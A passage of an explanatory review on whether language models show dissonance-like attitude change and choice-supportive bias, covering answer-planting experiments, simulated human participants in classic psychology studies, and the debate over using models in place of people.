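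4. Make two copies of the conversation. Leave the choice visible in one, and replace it with a neutral placeholder in the other.
5. Make a third copy, toss a coin, and write the winning destination into the model's turn as its choice.
6. In every copy, ask for a rating of one destination. Then rerun the conversation from the same point and ask for the other, so that neither rating can affect the other.
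7. Calculate the average spread in each version, using the averages from step 2 as the first ratings.

The copy with the placeholder serves the same purpose as the human group that rates twice before choosing. The choice is hidden in that copy and can't cause its spread, so the difference in spread between the first two copies is the effect of leaving the choice visible. This comparison is cleaner than the human one because the same choice determines which items are labeled chosen or rejected in both copies. The coin-toss copies resemble a blind choice, and their expected spread is zero if the inserted choice has no effect.

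Experimenters should delete the choice rather than tell the model to disregard it. In *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), a model answered a series of questions about videos. Telling it to ignore its earlier answers did not improve its accuracy, which fell from 58.0% to 54.7%.

Experiments also need to control for the order of the options. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models chose between two investments at a time and saw each pair in both orders. When one investment was plainly better, they never chose by position. When the two were about equally attractive, they picked the same position in both orders, and so a different investment each time, in 42% of pairs. A model choosing at random would do this half the time, so the figure doesn't prove a preference for one position, but it does show that close choices often don't follow the content of the options.

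If a model almost always picks whichever of two destinations is listed first, researchers could randomise which one it picks by randomising the order. The model would still make the choice itself, which avoids the risk that it will recognise an inserted answer as somebody else's. A comparison group would see the same pairs in the same orders without choosing, to check whether being listed first raises a rating on its own.

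Even a clean effect could have more than one cause. "I choose the island" is a favourable statement about the island, and its tone could carry over into the rating. A further version could test this by attributing the same choice to another model. If the spread were larger after the model's own choice, tone would be a less likely explanation for the difference.

### Commitment to a visible answer

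The best-controlled experiment so far used questions about facts rather than preferences. In the city-latitude test from *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), Gemma 3 kept its first answer more often when that answer was visible than when it was hidden. Some of the second prompts also contained advice, supposedly from another model. Without advice, the model never changed a visible answer but sometimes changed a hidden one, and those changes show how much comes from sampling and small differences in the prompt.

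The researchers also calculated the model's confidence in each latitude from the probabilities it gave the two answers. These add up to 1, so a rise in confidence in the chosen answer lowers confidence in the rejected one by the same amount, and the spread is twice the rise. Seeing its own answer raised the model's confidence in it by about 0.21, a spread of 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the answer hidden and no advice, the model's confidence was almost perfectly calibrated, so simply asking twice did not produce the effect.

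Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the model was just copying by asking it which of two numbers was even and planting the wrong answer in its earlier turn. The model abandoned the planted answer 74.5% of the time, but its own visible answer only 8.8% of the time. This rules out blind copying when the right answer is obvious. Copying could matter more in a choice between two equally attractive destinations, where the model would have no basis for recognizing a planted answer as wrong.

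As in a corrected version of Brehm's experiment, the model makes a real choice, the researchers take measurements before and after it, and the hidden condition controls for what the choice reveals. The bias also disappeared when the researchers attributed the first answer to another model. But becoming more confident that a latitude is correct is different from coming to like something more, and the model gives up nothing attractive by rejecting a wrong latitude.

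*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) also plants answers in a model's earlier turn, but measures their effect on a different question, as the change in the log-odds of the second answer, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is that answer's probability. Each model represents the planted "Yes" or "No" along one internal direction shared across topics, and the effect on later answers depends on the model's size and training. This is a reason to have the model in a free-choice experiment also rate some destinations outside the pair, as Brehm's students did. If those ratings also moved, the spread might partly reflect a general effect of having answered.

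### Choice-supportive bias

Choice-supportive bias is the tendency to credit a chosen option with more good qualities and a rejected one with more bad ones. Zhuang, Cao and colleagues tested 19 models for it in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*. The models chose between two job candidates, each with three good, three bad and three neutral traits assigned at random. They then explained what the neutral traits implied, and GPT-4o scored each explanation from −5 (unfavourable) to 5 (favourable). Most models scored near or above zero for the chosen candidate, and all scored below zero for the rejected one. The 284 people who did the same task averaged 2.11 for the chosen candidate and −2.17 for the rejected one.

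The models gave no ratings before choosing, and nobody assigned their choices at random, so the error Chen and Risen identified could explain some of this gap. A model that slightly likes a supposedly neutral trait will more often choose the candidate who has it, and will also describe that trait favourably afterwards.

Comparing two wordings of the prompt is less exposed to that error. When the prompt described the candidate as "chosen by you" instead of just "chosen", the average for the chosen candidate rose from 2.30 to 3.50 and the average for the rejected one fell from −1.6 to −2.3. Selection should work the same way under both wordings, so it can't easily explain why the gap grew from 3.9 to 5.8. But this increase of 1.9 is uncertain, with a standard error of about 2.5 if we take the published standard errors at face value and treat the four averages as independent.

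The same project included a memory test, in which a model chose between options that each had ten listed features and then had to say which option each feature belonged to. In *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this test to see whether further training could remove the bias. They trained the models on 2,500 examples, some of which presented the same feature as part of a chosen and of a rejected option. The gap between chosen and rejected options on positive features fell from 0.321 to −0.068 for GPT-4o mini, from 0.120 to 0.010 for GPT-4o, from 0.070 to 0.028 for Qwen3 and from 0.057 to 0.006 for DeepSeek-R1.

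This test is further from Brehm's design because it measures errors about what the text said rather than how much the model likes each option. A model that loses track of which option had a good feature might also reasonably guess that it was the one it chose.

We found no study in which a language model, answering as itself, rates a set of items, chooses between two it rated similarly and then rates them again, with controls for what the choice reveals about its existing preferences. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* includes a free-choice test, but its participants are simulated people, and the researchers adjusted the participants' decision rules until the simulations reproduced known effects.

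## Language models playing human participants

A language model can play two roles in an attitude experiment. It can be the participant, as when Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o for its own "true perceptions" of Putin. It can also simulate a participant. Researchers describe a person, such as a woman called Priya who has just spent half an hour turning pegs, and ask the model what she would say or do. Priya is then the participant, and the model writes her part as a novelist would.

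Results from a model answering as itself don't carry over to the same model playing a human participant, or vice versa. GPT-4o's own ratings may shift after it writes an essay, but whether it depicts Priya's opinions as shifting depends on what it has learned about people like her. A convincing Priya also doesn't show that the model's own answers change to fit what it has written, just as a novelist can write well about jealousy without being jealous. Bose found that adding one sentence of personality to a prompt could erase, weaken or reverse a classic effect, so the same model can behave differently on the same task when it plays a character.

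### Writing a theory as a series of questions

In April 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind, the University of Toronto and Caltech published *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, in which they put simulated people through three classic experiments. They used Concordia, a software library for simulations in which a game master describes each scene and decides the results of the characters' actions, as in Dungeons & Dragons. Gemma 2, a fairly small open model from Google, wrote the text for both the game master and the characters. They ran 50 simulations for each condition of each experiment.

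Every character has a name, a set of invented memories of growing up and a memory of signing up for the study. The simulation advances two minutes at a time. At each step, the software puts the character's memories and recent events into the prompt, and the model continues the text with what the character does next. To represent a theory, the researchers added questions for the model to answer before it decides on the action. For Festinger's theory, the model goes through these steps:

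1. Summarise the character's situation.
2. List three attitudes and three beliefs that matter in it.
3. Check whether any of these clash with each other or with what the character has done.
4. If there is a serious clash, note that it is causing the character discomfort.
5. Suggest three ways to resolve it, pick one, and store the result in memory as a new thought.

The version for Aronson's theory is similar, but the model looks only for clashes with the character's view of themselves as moral and competent. It also checks whether the character has recently reflected on a personal value, in which case it can leave the clash unresolved. In the version for Bem's theory, the model doesn't look for clashes. It infers what kind of person the character is from their actions, identifies the kind of situation, and predicts what such a person would do in it. Bem never specified a procedure, so the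 researchers borrowed this one from the political scientists March and Olsen.

A fourth character, the "minimal actor", was not based on a theory. It shows what Gemma 2 writes when the prompt contains a person and a situation but not the extra reasoning.

The instructions already contain some of the predictions. In step 3 of the Festinger version, the researchers tell the model not to count a clash as dissonance if the character acted for a significant reward. In step 5, they tell it that people tend to rationalise what they have done. If a well-paid character then keeps their opinion of the task, the model has largely followed its instructions. The questions for Bem's theory don't mention rewards, so the wording has less influence on the results for that version.

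Even with these instructions, the expected attitude change may not occur. In the researchers' worked example, Priya agrees to call a boring task enjoyable for five dollars. The model resolves the conflict by deciding that five dollars is reasonable payment for a quick favour, so her opinion of the task doesn't change.

### Products, pegs and a worm

The item-rating experiment follows Brehm's design with three modern products, including an air fryer and a smart speaker. In the boring-task experiment, characters turn pegs and then agree, for either $5 or $200, to tell the next participant, Bob, that the task was enjoyable. Characters in the control group tell Bob what they thought of the task, without payment.

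The third experiment comes from Comer and Laird (1975). The experimenter tells participants that they must eat a dead earthworm and leaves them waiting for ten minutes, then apologises for a mistake and says they can measure the worm instead. In the original study, 80% still chose to eat it, whereas nobody did in a group that had a choice from the start. Comer and Laird proposed that people had already made sense of the coming ordeal by drawing new conclusions about themselves.

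| | Original study | Festinger version | Aronson version | Bem version | Minimal actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in product ratings, hard choice | 0.86 | 1.18 | 1.55 | 1.45 | 0.20 |
| Change in product ratings, easy choice | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.29 | −0.50 | 0.02 |
| Enjoyment of pegs, small payment | 1.35 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.15 |
| Enjoyment of pegs, large payment | −0.05 | 0.09 | 0.39 | −0.02 | 1.33 |
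| Enjoyment of pegs, control | −0.45 | 0.22 | −0.81 | −0.46 | 0.40 |
| Ate the worm, first told to eat it | 80% | 60% | 78% | 86% | 0% |
| Ate the worm, free to choose throughout | 0% | 22% | 20% | 8% | 0% |

The simulations produced the main human pattern in all three experiments under all three theories, so they can't show which theory is right about people. The Festinger version did, however, separate the two worm groups least clearly.

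The human figures for product ratings may not be comparable with the simulated ones. Brehm's 0.86 is the spreading of alternatives, and only 0.20 of it came from the chosen product. The researchers label their own figures as changes in the chosen item's rating. If that label is right, the human figure for a hard choice should be 0.20, which is exactly what the minimal actor produced. (Elsewhere they describe measuring both items, so the label may just be loose.)

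The researchers also had characters write about a personal value before each experiment, to test Steele's idea that this reduces attitude change. The writing reduced attitude change under all three theories, but under Festinger's and Bem's it did so only when the value helped to justify the act, so the researchers chose suitable values themselves, such as helpfulness for the boring task.

### The minimal actor and GPT-4o

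The researchers report that the minimal actor showed no attitude change in any condition. They conclude that the shifts in the other characters came from the added reasoning steps and not from Gemma 2 itself. GPT-4o looks very different, since its ratings of Putin moved a long way after it wrote a single essay, with no added steps.

The description fits the worm experiment, in which the minimal actor never ate the worm, but not the boring task. Minimal actors who praised the pegs for $5 rated them 0.75 points higher than the control group did, and those who received $200 rated them 0.93 points higher. Based on the published standard errors, these differences are about four and five times their own standard error, so they are very unlikely to be due to chance. Only the reward pattern was missing, since the small payment didn't produce a larger shift than the large one.

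With a small payment, the Festinger version rose 0.70 points above its own control group, slightly less than the minimal actor did. The added steps mattered mainly with the large payment, where the instructions tell the model not to find dissonance and the shift disappeared.

The boring-task result resembles GPT-4o's more than the researchers' summary suggests. The minimal actor's shifts have effect sizes (d) of roughly 0.8 and 1.0, compared with 1.83 for GPT-4o's rating of Putin's leadership after writing a favourable essay. The minimal actor moved about 8% and 9% of the scale, compared with 13% for GPT-4o. The simplest explanation for GPT-4o's shift is that favourable text leads to more favourable text. That explanation would also work here, because the character's memory contained the agreement to call the task enjoyable and the conversation with Bob.

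Several differences could explain why GPT-4o still shifted more. It is almost certainly a much larger model, and it wrote 600 words about Putin, while the simulated characters had a brief chat. The researchers also gave the characters a memory of finding the pegs "tedious and somewhat boring", whereas GPT-4o's prompt contained no such statement about Putin.

The product ratings are harder to compare because the characters remembered their first ratings. A model that can see an earlier number is likely to repeat it, as Gemma 3 usually did with its answers about city latitudes. GPT-4o had no earlier rating of Putin to repeat. In the boring task, the characters did not remember earlier survey questions, and the minimal actor's ratings did differ from the control group's. In the worm experiment, the prompt contained an assignment to eat the worm but no praise for doing so, which left little favourable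 text to carry over.

The role may also matter, because Gemma 2 had to judge what a particular person with a particular past would think, whereas GPT-4o answered for itself. To separate the effect of the role from that of the model, researchers could have Gemma 2 write the Putin essays and rate him, once as itself and once as Priya, and repeat this with a larger model. If Gemma 2's ratings shifted only when it answered as itself, the role would explain much of the difference in results. If they hardly shifted in either case, the model would be the likelier explanation.

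### Adjusting the set-up until the effect appears

The researchers use "stabilising" to mean revising a simulation until it behaves as expected. They kept testing the three theories "until their decision logic successfully reproduced known empirical effects", and they report what went wrong along the way.

Characters rating products objected to surveillance or criticised capitalism, and often chose the item the researchers expected them to reject. Some characters treated turning the pegs as meditation. Others lied to Bob to help the experimenter, who seemed stressed, so they had a good reason to lie whatever the payment. When faced with the worm, characters raised animal rights and research ethics, or treated eating it as an adventure. One early version started every character in a library, which led some to think like academics.

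The researchers dealt with these problems mostly by adding text. They defined desirability as "net usefulness" and gave characters a memory of trusting the experimenter and having no ethical concerns. They had the experimenter explain that the peg task was not a test of skill or focus, and repeatedly reminded characters that $5 was very little or that $200 was generous. When writing about a personal value at first increased attitude change instead of reducing it, they added similar clarifications to keep the character's values from clashing with the task.

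Some of this is ordinary experimental practice. Festinger and Carlsmith also needed a task that people would find dull, because their theory makes no prediction about someone who enjoys turning pegs. The researchers argue that the adjustments reveal conditions the original theories left unstated, such as trust in the experimenter. This is a fair point, and psychologists could test it, for example by presenting the pegs to some participants as a mindfulness exercise. But some of the conditions may be peculiar to Gemma 2. For example, its characters' suspicion of smart speakers isn't evidence that people had to trust manufacturers for Brehm's experiment to work.

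*Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025), an earlier simulation of the boring task, had a similar problem. None of the software frameworks it compared reproduced the human result. The simulated people acknowledged their dissonance but did nothing to relieve it, so the researchers changed the prompts to let them choose actions that would.

The main problem is that if researchers revise a simulation until it matches a known result, the match can't also serve as a test of the simulation. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured how much the choice of model, settings and prompt can change a result. He simulated 85 survey respondents with 252 combinations of these and calculated the correlation between two questionnaires for each combination. The correlation was 0.26 in the human data and ranged from −0.40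 to 0.78 in the simulations. In one case, changing only the randomness setting moved it from 0.24 to −0.18.

Cummins also split the human respondents in half many times and tried to predict the correlation in one half from either the other half or the simulations. At least one simulation did better than the real people in 99.7% of the splits, although on average fewer than half of the simulations did. A researcher who can try many versions will therefore nearly always find one that looks excellent. The same approach, applied to a well-known published simulation of survey data, gave agreement with human results ranging from r = .23 to r = .84.

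*Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* claims only that its simulations demonstrate "mechanistic sufficiency", meaning that a series of steps based on each theory can generate the pattern. It adds that the work still needs systematic checks of how much the results depend on the wording. To learn something about people, researchers would have to finalise the set-up and then apply it to an experiment they had not used to adjust it.

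The tuition-fee experiment by Vaidis and colleagues would be a good one to simulate. In the Festinger version, the model checks only for contradictory acts that the character "freely chose", so it would probably produce a larger attitude shift among simulated students who were free to refuse. If it did, the simulation would repeat the textbook's mistake, because the real students showed no such difference.

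### Whether models can stand in for people

Some psychologists reject using language models in place of human participants. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* that models generalise to text that looks like their training data, not to situations with a similar meaning. They expect a model to be least reliable in situations that nobody has studied, and a new experiment is useful because it puts people in such a situation.

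Schröder and colleagues tested this with 30 short descriptions of moral and immoral acts. In a 2023 study led by Danica Dillion, GPT-3.5's ratings of a larger set of such descriptions had a correlation of .95 with people's ratings. Schröder and colleagues changed a word or two in each description so that the text stayed similar but the meaning changed. For example, cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" became cutting it off "to shave him". The researchers then had 374 Americans rate either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and gave both versions to four models.

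People's average rating of the beard-cutting rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o mini's barely moved, from −3.90 to −3.82. Across all 30 descriptions, people changed their ratings by 2.20 points on average and the models by 0.42 to 1.25. The correlation between original and reworded ratings was .54 for people, .89 for GPT-3.5 and .99 for GPT-4o mini. It was .80 for Llama 3.1 and .83 for Centaur, a version of Llama trained on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments. The Llama 3.1 and Centaur correlations didn't differ significantly from the human one after a correction for multiple tests, but in other analyses both models still responded to the rewording differently from people.

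Dillion, Liu and colleagues replied in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (2026) that some of the reworded items make little sense, such as one about rescuing a tree from an injured kitten. People found these items more confusing than the originals and disagreed more about them, which made the average human rating a less reliable target. The team wrote 72 clearer rewordings that still changed the original meaning, and collected ratings from 727 people. Ratings from four models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, correlated with the average human ratings of the new items at .89 to .95.

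This is a strong reply to the claim that models ignore changes of meaning in general, but it is less conclusive about the original 30 items. On those, the models' ratings were 1.08 points further from people's after the rewording. Adjusting for confusion and disagreement reduced this gap to 0.44 points, which is not statistically significant, but with so few items the true gap could be anywhere from zero to about one point. Some of the failures also involved clear sentences. People disapproved of a campaign to free "rightfully convicted prisoners", while GPT-4o mini rated it almost as highly as a campaign to free wrongfully convicted ones.

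Both teams mainly compared average ratings, but answers in a simulated sample should also vary as much as those in a real one. Early results were poor. In 2024, *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* reported that 99.6% of GPT-3.5's runs identified as strongly conservative. Later work suggests that asking one model the same question many times is a bad way to simulate a group of people. Dillion and colleagues generally got closer to the real spread of opinion by asking models to estimate it directly, for example as the percentage of people who would give each answer.

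With that method, though, the model forecasts responses instead of going through the experiment itself. Invented biographies keep the model in the participant's role but may not add enough variety. In the simulated boring task, ratings within each group had a standard deviation of about 0.7 to 1.1 points. The published averages and p-value for Festinger and Carlsmith's students imply a standard deviation of about 2 points.

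Attitude experiments also depend on differences between groups, and a model can get average opinions right while getting those differences wrong. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) reports that realistic-looking simulated answers are weak evidence that a simulation estimates an experiment's effect correctly. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) show in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* that even a correct estimate can mean little. They reanalysed GPT-4's predictions for 70 survey experiments. The predicted and actual effects correlated at r = .81 across 156 comparisons, and 58 predictions were close enough to count as a match. But 42 of those 58 effects were so small that always guessing "no effect" would also have matched them.

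GPT-4 did have some predictive ability, since it matched 16 effects that the constant guess missed, and random variation alone would produce about 1.6. A newer model did less well on a related task. Shao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 play respondents in two experiments that told people how many others support action on climate change. This information moved real people's beliefs about what others think by 0.351 standard deviations, and the simulated people's by only 0.065.

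The same check shows which results from the tuition-fee experiment could validate a simulation. A guess of "no effect" counts as a match if

|b| + 1.645 × SE < margin,

where b is the human effect and SE is its standard error. For the choice effect, b is −0.03 and the confidence interval implies an SE of about 0.036, so the left side is about 0.09. Even with a strict margin of 0.10, a simulation that ignored choice completely would pass. The effect of writing the essay, at d = 0.26, is more useful. With a margin of 0.20, the constant guess fails, so a simulation would have to produce some attitude change to match the students.
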